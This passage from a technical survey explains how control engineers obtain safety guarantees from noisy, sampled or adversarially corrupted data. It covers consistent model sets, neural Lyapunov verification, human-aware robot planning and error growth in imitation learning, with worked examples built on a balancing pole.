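An engineer who builds a pole from spare parts may not know that its factor is 1.2. She can measure how the pole moves and fit a number, but the disturbances that the controller must later withstand also affect the measurements. The fitted number is therefore slightly wrong, and a proof about the fitted pole may not hold for the real one. Since the late 2010s, researchers have accounted for such errors in the proof itself. Depending on the case, they have to learn the model, the distribution of the noise or the controller.

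### All models that fit the data

With its motor off, the pole follows x⁺ = ax + w. The engineer knows that |w| ≤ 0.1 but not that a = 1.2. She measures the pole moving from a lean of 1 to 1.26, and from a lean of 2 to 2.35.

- In the first, the push was 1.26 − a. It lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so a is between 1.16 and 1.36.
- In the second, the push was 2.35 − 2a, so a is between 1.125 and 1.225.

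Together they leave 1.16 ≤ a ≤ 1.225. This interval is the set of all models consistent with the data, and it contains the true value if the bound on w is correct. A least-squares fit gives 1.192, which is closer to the true value than most of the interval but comes with no guarantee.

A property that holds for every model in the set also holds for the real pole. Under the gentle rule u = −0.7x, the closed-loop factor lies between 0.46 and 0.525, so the gain is at most 1/(1 − 0.525), or about 2.1, compared with 2 when a is known exactly. Pushes of up to 0.1 then leave a long-run lean of at most 0.21, only slightly more than the 0.2 limit for a known a.

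A measurement at lean x determines a to within 0.1/|x|, so larger leans give tighter bounds and a measurement at x = 0 gives no bound. With several variables, the recorded states and inputs must vary in every direction, which the engineer can check by computing the rank of a matrix of the data.

She cannot check the noise bound in the same way. Suppose the first push was 0.15 and the second 0.1, so that she measures 1.35 and 2.5. Her intervals are then 1.25 to 1.45 and 1.2 to 1.3. Their overlap, 1.25 to 1.3, excludes the true value, but she cannot tell this from the calculation. If the second measurement had been 2.35 as before, the intervals would not have overlapped and she would have noticed the error.

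### One controller for every consistent model

Van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, design a controller for x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w when both matrices are unknown. They bound the total energy of the noise rather than each push. For the two measurements above, each squared push is at most 0.01, so

(1.26 − a)² + (2.35 − 2a)² ≤ 0.02

which gives 1.139 ≤ a ≤ 1.245. The interval is wider than before, because the energy bound allows one push to exceed 0.1 if the other is small. In return, there is only one quadratic inequality however many measurements the engineer makes. Stability under u = −0.7x is a quadratic inequality too, (a − 0.7)² < 1. The remaining task is to decide whether the first inequality implies the second.

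Vladimir Yakubovich's S-lemma, from the 1970s, answers this. Write the two conditions as g(a) ≥ 0 and f(a) ≥ 0, with

g(a) = 0.02 − (1.26 − a)² − (2.35 − 2a)² and f(a) = 1 − (a − 0.7)²

If g is positive somewhere, then f ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0 exactly when there is a number α ≥ 0 such that f − αg is never negative. Here α = 1 works, since

f(a) − g(a) = 4(a − 1.315)² + 0.683

and so f is at least 0.683 for every consistent a.

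Van Waarde and colleagues proved a version of the lemma for matrices. It lets a standard convex solver search for the controller and a Lyapunov function together, and the problem's size does not depend on the number of measurements. The condition is necessary and sufficient for the existence of a controller that stabilizes all systems consistent with the measurements with one common quadratic Lyapunov function. The search would miss a controller that needs a different function for each system.

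One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. Both a and b in x⁺ = ax + bu + w are unknown, the state goes from 0 to 0 to 1 to 0 under the inputs −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and the noise energy is at most 1. The consistent pairs satisfy

(b/2)² + (1 − b/2)² + (a − 1.5b)² ≤ 1

The controller u = −1.5x gives the closed-loop factor a − 1.5b. Rearranging the inequality shows that the square of this factor is at most b − b²/2, which never exceeds ½. The factor therefore stays below 0.71 in absolute value for every system consistent with the three measurements, even though those measurements leave both a and b quite uncertain. Two earlier design methods, whose conditions are sufficient but not necessary, produce no controller from the same data.

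In a larger test, van Waarde and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 20 samples from an unstable system with three state variables at each of six noise levels. When the squared size of the noise was at most 0.5, they found a stabilizing controller from every data set. At 2.4, they found one from 73 of the 100 data sets.

They also computed a controller for a fighter aircraft model with six variables from 750 samples. The squared H2 norm, which measures how strongly noise comes through in a chosen output, was 1.007, compared with an optimum of 1.000 when the model is fully known. With noise a hundred times as strong, the value rose to 3.579, but a tighter bound on the same noise brought it down to 2.706. A good bound is easy to get in a simulation, where they could check it against the noise they had generated, but in a flight test the noise cannot be observed separately.

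### Reachable sets without a model

Verification can use the same idea. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, represent the consistent models by a matrix zonotope, which is a zonotope with matrices in place of vectors. The reachable sets then follow

next set = (all consistent matrices) × (current states and inputs) ⊕ W

For the two measurements, the calculation amounts to taking the least-squares estimate of a and bounding its error. The error is (w₁ + 2w₂)/5, at most 0.06 in size, so a lies between 1.132 and 1.252. This interval is again wider than necessary because the calculation treats the two pushes as independent, even though both must fit the same a. A constrained matrix zonotope adds that requirement and recovers the exact interval. The table compares the descriptions for a pole that starts at x = 1 with its motor off.

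| Description of the model | Values of a | Largest lean after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| a known exactly | 1.2 | 2.09 |
| Constrained matrix zonotope | 1.16 to 1.225 | 2.21 |
| Energy bound | 1.139 to 1.245 | 2.31 |
| Matrix zonotope | 1.132 to 1.252 | 2.34 |

Alanwar and colleagues tested a linear system with five state variables, using 30 data points from three short runs. All the computed sets contained the true reachable sets. The plain version took 8 milliseconds, only slightly longer than the calculation with a known model, while the constrained version took 12 seconds. With several variables, even the constrained version is somewhat conservative, because it over-approximates the product of two constrained sets.

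The guarantee depends on the type of model as well as on the noise bound. When Alanwar and colleagues applied the linear algorithm to a chemical reactor, which is nonlinear, the sets it computed did not contain the reactor's reachable sets. For nonlinear systems, they instead assume a limit L on how steeply the unknown function f changes. If L is 1.3 and a data point lies within 0.05 of x, then f(x) differs from the value of f at that point by at most 0.065, which the algorithm adds to the uncertainty. The data then have to cover the whole region. Placing a point every 0.1 between −2 and 2 takes about 40 points for one variable and 64,000 for three.

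In practice L is unknown too. Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating it from the steepest slope between data points, which works well if the data are spread evenly but misses a steep stretch between two points. They tested the method on a small autonomous car, using data from other drives and computing sets only one step ahead. The car's true path stayed inside those sets.

Researchers are still developing other ways to bound the model error for linear systems, as in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (2026). For symbolic abstractions, Salamati uses sampled trajectories to bound how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, and derives how many samples the bound requires.

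### Noise known only from samples

In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) assume that A and B are known but the distribution of the disturbance w, such as wind, is not. The controller must steer the system to a goal and away from unsafe regions with at least a given probability.

They divide the state space into cells, as in a symbolic abstraction, but define the actions differently. On the pole's 20-cell grid, the same input applied throughout a cell, which widened each successor interval by 1.2h. Here an action is a target point, and the controller calculates the input that would take the undisturbed system there from its exact state. For the target 0, this input is −0.6 at x = 0.5 and −0.72 at x = 0.6. An action is available in a cell only if the motor is strong enough to do this from every point in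 the cell. The next state is then the target plus w, wherever in the cell the system was, so the same noise samples can be used for every cell. This method requires the controller to know the state exactly and to have at least as many independent inputs as state variables. A drone model with position, velocity and one input has too few inputs, so Badings and colleagues merge two time steps into one.

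To estimate the probability of landing in a cell, they add each of N noise samples to the target and count how many miss the cell. If m samples miss, the lower bound p on the probability solves

β/(2N) = chance that at most m of N independent draws miss, if each hits with probability p

and a similar equation gives an upper bound. The interval between them contains the true probability with confidence 1 − β. Without the N on the left, these would be the classical (Clopper–Pearson) confidence limits for a proportion.

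If no sample misses, the equation is simply pᴺ = β/(2N). Suppose the controller aims for upright, the pole counts as safe while |x| ≤ 0.1, and no measured push exceeded 0.1. With β = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Number of samples | Probability of staying safe for one step | For ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 0.906 | at least 0.37 |
| 1,000 | at least 0.988 | at least 0.89 |
| 10,000 | at least 0.9986 | at least 0.986 |

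Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, would give only 0.949 for one step with 1,000 samples. Badings and colleagues found that their intervals were much tighter than Hoeffding's for probabilities near 0 or 1 and slightly wider for probabilities in between.

They tested the formula on a one-dimensional system whose noise is spread evenly between −4 and 4, for a cell with a true probability of 0.25. They used between 25 and 12,800 samples and repeated each experiment 100,000 times. If exactly a quarter of the samples land in the cell and β is 0.001, the interval narrows from about 0.18 to 0.33 with 800 samples to about 0.23 to 0.27 with 12,800.

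A full model has many such intervals, and all of them must be correct. With 20 starting cells and 21 possible targets for each (the 20 cells and one state for everything outside the grid), there are 420 intervals, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 420β. On a regular grid, only the position of the cell relative to the target matters, which reduces the number of intervals to 59. For an overall confidence of 99 per cent, β must then be 0.01/59, and with 1,000 samples the one-step bound in the table falls only from 0.988 to 0.984. Raising the confidence therefore takes few extra samples, and most of the samples are needed to prove that rare events are rare.

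The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which an opponent can choose any transition probabilities within given intervals. The algorithm finds the controller with the highest worst-case probability of success. If that probability meets the required threshold, the real system also meets it, with the stated confidence. If the threshold is out of reach even under the most favourable probabilities, the algorithm reports that the task is infeasible on this model. Otherwise, it collects more samples and tries again. Each new attempt adds another chance that unrepresentative samples will give a wrong result, so an engineer who wants 99 per cent confidence over several rounds should divide the allowed 1 per cent chance of error among them.

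Badings and colleagues assign probability zero to any cell in which no sample lands. In the example with 100 samples, this shortcut would make the safe cell the only one the pole could reach and raise the bound from 0.906 to 1. With the shortcut, the guarantee also depends on the assumption that whatever did not occur in the samples cannot occur.

*Safe Control Under Uncertainty*, the research group's overview, reports that for a drone with six state variables under turbulence, the method picks a short, narrow path between obstacles in weak wind and a longer path around them in strong wind. A worst-case design with one bound for all weather would have to plan for strong wind even when the wind is weak.

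The method requires independent samples for the intervals to be correct, and independent pushes during operation for the ten-step probability to be the product of ten one-step probabilities. If the engineer recorded 1,000 pushes in ten gusts, and the wind hardly changed within each gust, she has only about ten independent samples. With N = 10, the one-step bound falls from 0.988 to 0.47. The opponent in this model is also weaker than in a worst-case game, because it sets the probabilities of the pushes but does not choose the pushes themselves. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who chooses pushes by watching the state.

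### Measurements that an attacker has corrupted

With such an attacker, there may be no useful bound on w. A single push of 3 in the data ruins the consistency set from the beginning of this section. Other methods allow pushes of any size, as long as enough steps are free of them.

Suppose the engineer starts the pole from a lean of 1 five times, and an attacker interferes with three of the runs. The next leans are 1.2, 1.2, 4, −3 and 9. Least squares takes their average, 2.48. The ℓ1-norm estimator instead chooses the a with the smallest sum of absolute errors,

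|x₁⁺ − ax₁| + |x₂⁺ − ax₂| + …

which here is the median, 1.2. It is exactly right although most of the data are corrupt. It works because the two clean runs agree with each other while the attacks pull in different directions. If all three attacks had been upward, say to 3, 4 and 9, the median would have been 3.

When the starting leans differ, each measurement counts in proportion to its lean. The sum for the corrupt steps adds the lean of each step where the attack pushed in the positive direction and subtracts the lean of each step where it pushed in the negative direction. The estimator is certain to recover a exactly if the size of this sum is less than the total |x| of the clean steps. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proves a condition of this form for systems with many variables, only some of which are measured. In that condition,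 past inputs replace the leans, and the clean data must outweigh the attacks in every direction. The proof first treats systems in which the effect of an input disappears after a fixed number of steps, and then extends to others.

The share of corrupt data that still allows exact recovery depends on what the attacker controls. *Outliers and Random Noises in System Identification* (2012) shows that exact recovery is possible without any probabilistic assumption about the outliers if their share stays below a certain fraction. Baturalp Yalcin, Javad Lavaei and Murat Arcak later proved that it is possible even when more than half of the data are corrupt. They assume that attacks happen either at regular intervals or at each step with a fixed probability. Above one half, the attack values also need some restriction, because if the attacker always pushed the pole further in the direction it leans,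 the corrupt steps would outweigh the clean ones.

*Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) proves that the estimator recovers the system exactly, even when the attacks have a systematic direction, if the probability of an attack at any given time is below 0.5 and the data vary enough in every direction.

Random timing is essential to this result. For example, suppose two clean steps from a lean of 0.5 both lead to 0.6, and one attacked step from a lean of 2 leads to 3.4 instead of 2.4. Only a third of the data are corrupt, but the attacked step has a weight of 2 and the clean ones together have a weight of 1, so the estimate is 1.7 instead of 1.2. An attacker who can see the state would wait for such moments, and limiting how often he attacks doesn't prevent that.

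These attacks physically push the pole, and the engineer measures the result correctly. An attack that pushes the pole to a lean of 9 helps her in one respect, because the next clean step starts from 9 and gets a large weight. A falsified sensor reading is worse because it spoils both the step that ends with it and the step that begins with it.

Exact recovery also requires w to be zero whenever there is no attack. If the steps without attacks contain ordinary noise, the median is only close to a. The 2012 paper allows for outliers and random noise together, and *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) studies the same combination. If the attacks continue after the engineer switches on her controller, a single push of 5 takes the pole out of the safe set, even if she knows a exactly.

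### Neural networks as controllers

Given a model, the controller can also be learned. A neural network can steer from camera images or other sensor data for which nobody could write a rule, but training alone does not guarantee its behavior in states that did not occur in training. To obtain a guarantee, researchers train a Lyapunov function V together with the controller and then verify the pair. If the specification is safety rather than stability, a barrier function can replace V.

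*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang et al., 2024) uses a form of V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the network's weights are. One such form is the absolute difference between the network's outputs at x and at the target, plus a distance term. Yang and colleagues then only have to prove that V decreases at every step throughout a region around the target, and they do this with tools that computer scientists developed to verify neural networks.

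The pole's controller u = −1.2x, capped at full force, happens to be a small neural network:

u = 1 − relu(1.2x + 1) + relu(1.2x − 1)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take V = |x| and no disturbance. To prove that V decreases for all x between 1 and 2, the simplest verifier bounds each part separately. The first relu lies between 2.2 and 3.4 and the second between 0.2 and 1.4, so u lies between −2.2 and 0.2 and the next state between −1 and 2.6. That is too wide to prove anything. In reality u is −1 throughout, but the verifier has forgotten that both relus depend on the same x.

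Branch and bound splits the interval and tries again. Halves are still too wide. With quarters it works:

| Current lean | Bounds on the next state | Decrease proved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | −0.1 to 0.8 | yes |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1.1 | yes |
| 1.5 to 1.75 | 0.5 to 1.4 | yes |
| 1.75 to 2 | 0.8 to 1.7 | yes |

If pushes of up to 0.1 are allowed, the last two intervals fail and the verifier must split them once more. Near x = 0 splitting never finishes, because V is almost zero there and the error of any interval exceeds it. Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target or treat it separately.

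Modern verifiers track some of the dependence between neurons and need far fewer pieces, but the number can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Controllers without access to the full state need a second network, an observer, to estimate it from the sensor output. The proof must then cover every combination of true state and estimation error. This doubles the number of variables, from six to twelve for a drone with six, and makes these controllers much harder to verify. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work with neural Lyapunov functions mostly gave guarantees only for controllers with access to the full state. Their formulation covers both cases.

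*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) moves the splitting of the state space into training. The network learns from bounds over whole regions rather than from single points, so training favours controllers that are easy to verify as well as stable.

Errors in the training data affect this method differently from the others. They can produce a controller that fails verification or passes only for a small region, but they cannot make a completed proof wrong, because the proof refers to the finished network and the equation, not the data. If the engineer fitted the equation to measurements, however, the guarantee again depends on the accuracy of those measurements.

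### What the guarantees need from the data

Suppose an attacker has replaced ten of 1,000 measurements. The proof based on the consistency set holds only if the errors stay within the noise bound. In principle, the engineer could discard every possible set of ten measurements and keep each model that fits the remaining measurements in at least one case, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets. The counting method is easier to repair because ten false samples can change the number of misses by at most ten. Adding ten to the count lowers the one-step bound for the pole from 0.988 to about 0.968. The ℓ1-norm estimator may be unaffected if the clean measurements have little noise and the false ones do not carry too much weight.

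| Method | What the engineer must know | What the data must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent model sets | type of model | every error within a known bound; states and inputs that vary in every direction |
| Interval probabilities | the equation | independent samples from the distribution that applies later |
| ℓ1-norm estimation | type of model | enough clean steps; attack times that do not depend on the state |
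| Verified neural networks | the equation, with any error bounded | nothing for soundness; good coverage for success |

The data can sometimes contradict these conditions, as when two intervals for *a* do not overlap, but only physical knowledge can confirm them. For example, a motor's data sheet states its maximum force, and an engineer can leave enough time between two wind measurements for the gusts to become unrelated.

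## People in the control loop and as demonstrators, 2014 to 2026

A person's body limits how fast she can walk or reach, so an engineer can treat someone near a robot as a disturbance with a known bound and apply the same worst-case methods used for wind. However, under such a bound, the robot often has no safe action available.

### Everything a person could do

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small quadcopter has to cross a room where someone is walking. The room is 3.66 metres square. The person walks at about 1 metre per second, and the quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 metres per second along each axis. The quadcopter must stay outside a square of side 0.3 metres around the person, whatever height it flies at.

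Suppose she can turn in any direction at any time. The set of places she could be is then a disc whose radius grows by a metre every second. If she starts in the middle of the room, the disc covers the whole floor after 2.6 seconds, in which time the quadcopter has moved at most 0.65 metres along either axis. No fixed flight plan longer than 2.6 seconds can be proved collision-free. Feedback doesn't help either, because she is faster than the quadcopter and could catch it.

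Engineers can make the worst-case approach usable by proving a weaker guarantee, for example only that the robot will have stopped before anyone can touch it. The proof then only has to cover the braking time. If a robot needs half a second to stop and a person can move at one metre per second, the person can come half a metre closer while it brakes. The robot must therefore start to brake when the gap is half a metre plus its own stopping distance. The person may still walk into the robot after it has stopped. In a crowd, somebody is nearly always close enough to make the robot brake, so it hardly moves.

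Some researchers object to modeling people as disturbances. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page *Formal Models of Human Control and Interaction with Cyber-Physical Systems* calls models of this kind "very impoverished" and proposes to verify systems against models of human cognition. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on human-aware cars, writes that humans "are not simply a disturbance that needs to be avoided". Both argue for using what is known about how people behave.

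### Sets fitted to recordings

The approach closest to worst-case analysis keeps a bounded disturbance set but fits it to measurements. Stefan Liu (2024) does this in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* using reachset conformance, the condition under which a safety proof for a model also holds for the real system. He measures people and robots together and adapts the disturbance set until the model covers the measurements.

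Suppose a model predicts a worker's hand position a tenth of a second ahead by assuming constant velocity, and its errors in five recordings are 2, −3, 1, 4 and −2 centimetres. The fitted disturbance set is the interval from −3 to 4, which is 7 centimetres wide. Assuming only that the hand moves no faster than 2 metres per second would give an interval 40 centimetres wide. The narrower interval lets the robot work much closer to the worker. Liu reports that verifying robots' motion while they run made them more efficient, and that they could avoid collisions without the fixed protective zones that a current safety standard for care robots requires.

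But a model that covers the recordings may not cover the next person, whose hand may be off by 6 centimetres. Liu cites an argument that robots among people need a failure probability below 10⁻⁸, and that learning methods cannot compute reliable confidence bounds for events that rare. The argument was made against probabilistic models, but it also applies to fitted sets. An engineer would need about 300 million independent recordings, none with an error outside the interval, to show with 95 per cent confidence that such errors are that rare.

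### A confidence that falls when the person surprises the model

Fisac and colleagues assume more about the person, namely that she is probably walking to a goal g. If she is at x and considers a step u, the path to the goal via that step has length |u| + |x + u − g|. The model makes each step less likely the longer this path is:

probability of u is proportional to exp(−β × path length)

The number β is usually called rationality. Fisac and colleagues read it as the robot's confidence in its own model. Take a person whose goal is 4 metres straight ahead and who takes steps of 1 metre in one of four directions:

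| Step | Path length | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 4 m | 25% | 56% | 99.3% |
| left, or right | 5.12 m | 25% each | 18% each | 0.4% each |
| back | 6 m | 25% | 8% | under 0.01% |

The robot updates its probabilities for β after every step she takes. Suppose it uses only two values, β = 0 and β = 5, and gives β = 5 a probability of 99 per cent after she has walked straight for a while. It then predicts a step to the left with probability 0.6 per cent. She steps left to avoid coffee on the floor. That step was about 70 times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 5, so by Bayes' rule the probability of β = 5 drops to 59 per cent, and that of a further step left rises to 10 per cent. Fisac and colleagues let the quadcopter fly only where the predicted chance of a collision is at most 1 per cent, so it can no longer take a path to her left that was acceptable before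 the step. Their implementation uses about ten values of β and gives old observations less weight over time, because she may return to her route.

The resulting certificate has a worst-case bound on the quadcopter's deviation from its planned path, which holds for all wind within a limit, but only a probability for the person's position. The probabilistic part is much weaker than it may seem. Its threshold of one per cent is a million times the 10⁻⁸ in the argument that Liu cites, and zero confidence in the model (β = 0) means random wandering, not worst-case behaviour. If someone needs four particular steps to reach the quadcopter, this model gives her a chance of 1 in 256, although a person walking towards it on purpose would take those steps with certainty. Because 1 in 256 is below one per cent, the robot would accept the risk even with zero confidence in its model.

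### Handing control back

When no controller can guarantee safety, a car can also ask the driver to take over. Sadigh's thesis includes a synthesis method for this, with software dating from 2014. Ordinary synthesis stops if the specification is impossible to meet, but this algorithm goes on to compute the environment's winning strategy and look for moves that strategy needs to succeed.

On the icy ramp, for example, the controller cannot guarantee safety from position 3, because the vehicle may slide to 4 and then to 5, off the ramp. If the slide from 3 to 4 never happens, reversing is safe. So the method builds a controller that is correct under this assumption, and a monitor that detects the slide. If the slide occurs, an alarm alerts the driver one step before the vehicle can leave the ramp. A driver who needs two steps to respond would have to take over at once, since position 3 is only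 two steps from the edge.

In general, the user sets a response time T, and the alarm must come at least T steps before any failure. Often several different sets of moves could serve as triggers for the alarm. Alarms far from the danger call the driver when nothing would have gone wrong, while alarms close to it are more likely to be needed. The algorithm gives each move a weight that reflects both concerns, then finds the set with the lowest total weight by computing a minimum cut through a graph. In Sadigh's test case, a car must follow another and keep it in sight, but a third car can block its view. With T = 1, the method found three combined moves of the other two cars that should trigger an alarm.

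The proof covers the automatic controller up to the handover. After that, the outcome depends on the driver, who has to respond within T steps and then manage a situation that the algorithm could not. T is therefore a bound on human behaviour that needs to be justified.

### A driver model with a bounded error

Sadigh also examined what happens if an autonomous car's model of another driver is slightly wrong. The model is a reward function R, learned from recorded driving, that scores every trajectory. The car assumes that the other driver will choose the highest-scoring trajectory given the car's own actions, and plans accordingly. The driver's true reward function R† is unknown, but suppose it differs from R by less than δ on every trajectory. The task is to find a driver within this bound who causes a collision.

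There are infinitely many such functions R†, but Sadigh shows that the search does not have to go through them. A trajectory is the favourite of some driver within the bound exactly when

its learned score > best learned score − 2δ

One δ is included in case the model scores the driver's preferred trajectory too low, and the other in case it scores its predicted trajectory too high. Conversely, a driver would prefer any given trajectory that passes the test if their true score were δ higher than the model's for that trajectory and δ lower for all others.

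Suppose the model scores "keep speed" at 1.00, "slow down a little" at 0.95 and "accelerate into the gap" at 0.85. With δ = 0.05, any action scoring above 0.90 is possible, so the car must be prepared for the driver to slow down. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.80 and the driver may also accelerate. The task is then to find the trajectory above the limit that is worst for the autonomous car.

Sadigh ran it on two simulated situations:

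| Situation | Smallest δ at which the search broke the safety requirement | Result at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous car changes lane | 0.11 | no violation found |
| Autonomous car crosses an intersection | 0.025 | violation |

At the intersection, an error of 0.015 only brought the other car closer, but at 0.05 the two cars collided. Both manoeuvres had looked safe under the learned model.

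The value of 0.1 comes from an experiment in which a person compared pairs of trajectories 100 times, a form of preference data. If the model scores trajectory A at 0.6 and B at 0.5 but the person prefers B, the model must overrate A relative to B by more than 0.1. If the person prefers A, any such overrating is less than 0.1. Each answer places the difference between the model's two errors above or below a known number. From all the answers, the algorithm estimates how large these differences usually are. The estimated share of differences below a number has to rise with that number, so the algorithm averages neighbouring answers that contradict this. The engineer then picks 2δ so that only a tolerated share of the differences exceeds it.

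This makes the bound much less firm than the theorem that uses it. The thesis gives a level of 0.74 for δ = 0.1, but does not make clear whether that is the confidence or the tolerated error. On the more favourable reading, up to 26 per cent of the differences may still exceed δ, and the lane change has a margin of only 0.01. The comparisons also record what people say they prefer, which may not be how they drive, and the method treats every answer as free of noise. The search is a local optimisation that can miss the worst trajectory, and Sadigh suspects that it sometimes did. If it finds a collision, that shows that the plan's safety depends on the model's accuracy, but finding none does not prove that the lane change is safe.

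### Small changes that change the meaning

A common specification for neural networks that classify images is that a small change to the input must not change the answer. In *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, a set of lecture slides, Changliu Liu (2023) asks whether networks that predict people's intentions from their movements should meet the same requirement. In her example, a worker at a table is either reaching for a part or assembling one. A small change to the recorded trajectory may be meaningless, and then the prediction should stay the same. But it may also turn the movement into the beginning of a different action, and then the prediction should change. Liu calls this second kind of change a false adversary.

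A training method of hers from 2021 takes the distinction into account. A verification tool searches for small changes that alter the network's prediction, a human expert labels the changed trajectories, and the network trains on them with those labels. Ordinary adversarial training would simply give each changed trajectory the label of the original. The table shows how often the networks classified intentions correctly:

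| Passes through the training data | No added examples | Original labels kept | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 2,000 | 85.3% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| 5,000 | 81.6% | 58.5% | 92.0% |

Requiring robustness everywhere made the network learn many wrong labels here. For the pole, a disturbance of size 0.1 means the same thing wherever it occurs, but with human movements someone first has to decide which changes count as disturbances. In this method, a person decides case by case.

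### Why small errors in imitation grow

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task, and an algorithm fits a controller to the recorded states and inputs. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction of the person's next input. But when the fitted controller runs, its inputs determine which states come next, and those may differ from the states in the demonstrations.

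In an extreme case of the pole example, the expert uses the gentle rule u = −0.7x, and every demonstration starts exactly upright, without any pushes. The expert never has to act, so the rule "always apply zero" reproduces the demonstrations without error. Under that rule, a single push of 0.01 in operation grows by a fifth per step and takes the pole out of the safe set at the thirtieth step.

Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, give a general bound that allows the gap between imitator and expert to grow exponentially with the number of steps T. The bound is much tighter if the expert's closed loop is incrementally stable, meaning that nearby trajectories converge. If they converge exponentially, the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε² and does not depend on T. Convergence is slower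 in systems whose pull towards the target weakens close to it. For one family of these systems, the number is proportional to T³/ε⁴, so a task twice as long needs eight times as many demonstrations. These results also require the imitator to be incrementally stable, which is hard to enforce in practice.

Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) dropped that requirement in *TaSIL*. They treat the imitator as the expert plus a disturbance equal to the difference between the two inputs. A form of input-to-state stability then limits how far the trajectories can separate. The pole under the gentle rule has a gain of 2, so an imitator whose input is never off by more than 0.05 stays within 0.1 of the expert.

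"Never" here refers to the states that the imitator visits, and the demonstrations only show its error in the expert's states. Suppose the error is e on the demonstrated trajectory and increases by s for each unit of distance from it. The largest gap Γ then satisfies

Γ ≤ 2(e + sΓ), and so Γ ≤ 2e/(1 − 2s) if s is below ½.

With e = 0.01 and s = 0.3, the gap is at most 0.05. The rule "always apply zero" has e = 0 but s = 0.7, and the bound fails, as it should. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore keep s small by training the imitator to match the expert's derivatives as well as the inputs. On simulated robots, this outperformed behaviour cloning and two methods that collect extra data, one by asking the expert what to do in states the imitator reached and the other by disturbing the expert during the demonstrations.

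The same calculation applies to demonstrators who make mistakes, although these papers assume an expert worth copying. A constant error in the input adds to e, and its effect stays bounded. An error in how strongly the demonstrator reacts adds to s and is more dangerous. At a lean of 0.1, the correct input is −0.07. If the recorded input is −0.01, a mistake of only 0.06, a learner that fits a straight line through this point and zero gets the rule u = −0.1x. The closed-loop factor is then 1.1, and the pole falls. Averaging over many demonstrations removes independent slips but doesn't correct a habit of reacting too weakly.

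### Stable systems that imitation destabilises

One might hope that a system that is stable without any controller is safe from this. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that it is not. Their main theorem assumes that

- the system is smooth, and the effect of any perturbation dies out exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all;
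- the expert is smooth, deterministic and free of errors;
- the learner sees n demonstrations of H steps, doesn't know the system's equation and cannot experiment;
- the imitator is "simple", meaning that it is a smooth function of the current state, plus at most some noise whose distribution is the same in every state.

They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can bring the error on the expert's data down to the order of ε = n^(−s/k), where s and k describe how smooth the function to be learned is and how many variables it has. But whatever algorithm produces the simple imitator, for some problem in the family its error in operation is at least

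C · min(1.05ᴴ · ε, 1/(ML²))

C does not depend on n or H. L limits how steep the imitator's rule may be, and M limits how curved it may be. After 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 131.

The core of the proof fits on two lines. The learner faces one of these systems, with states x and y and inputs u and v, and doesn't know which:

System 1: x⁺ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, y⁺ = −0.75x + v

System 2: x⁺ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, y⁺ = v

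Both systems return to zero without control. In system 1, the factor 1.5 would make x grow, but x also drives y negative, and y pulls x back. The expert knows which system it is controlling and can bring it to zero in one step. All demonstrations start with x = 0, and from there the expert applies u = −0.75y and v = 0 in both systems, so the recordings are identical.

A linear imitator that agrees with them has u = ax − 0.75y for some number a that the data do not determine. It cancels the influence of y on x, which had kept system 1 stable, and leaves x⁺ = (1.5 + a)x in one system and x⁺ = (a − 0.875)x in the other. In the first, x shrinks only if a lies between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second only if a lies between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a makes x shrink in both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, lets x grow by 19 per cent per step in either system, so an error of 0.01 exceeds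 1 after 27 steps. In the full construction, that initial error comes from a curved function that the learner can fit only approximately.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested various imitators on a system of this type and measured how far they strayed in a direction in which the expert stays at zero. During one training run of behaviour cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the deviation in operation rose, so an engineer who monitored only the held-out error would have kept training. Random inputs caused larger deviations than the learned controllers at first but smaller ones in the long run, because the system's own dynamics damp their effects. For the same reason, executing eight predicted actions in a row without measuring the state also avoided the exponential growth in deviation.

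Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that such chunks of actions work if the system is stable without feedback. The pole is unstable without feedback, and eight steps without it would multiply an error by 4.3. Simchowitz and colleagues show that for unstable systems with enough state variables, no method that learns only from observing the expert can avoid exponential growth in error.

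The remaining remedy is better data. If the demonstrated states spread in every direction around the expert's path, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H for a smooth, stabilizing expert. Zhang and colleagues get this spread by adding noise to some of the demonstrations. Flawless demonstrations are poor training data because they never show how the expert recovers. Knowing the equation would also help, since the learner could then rule out every imitator that makes the system unstable.

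### Safe sets learned from demonstrations

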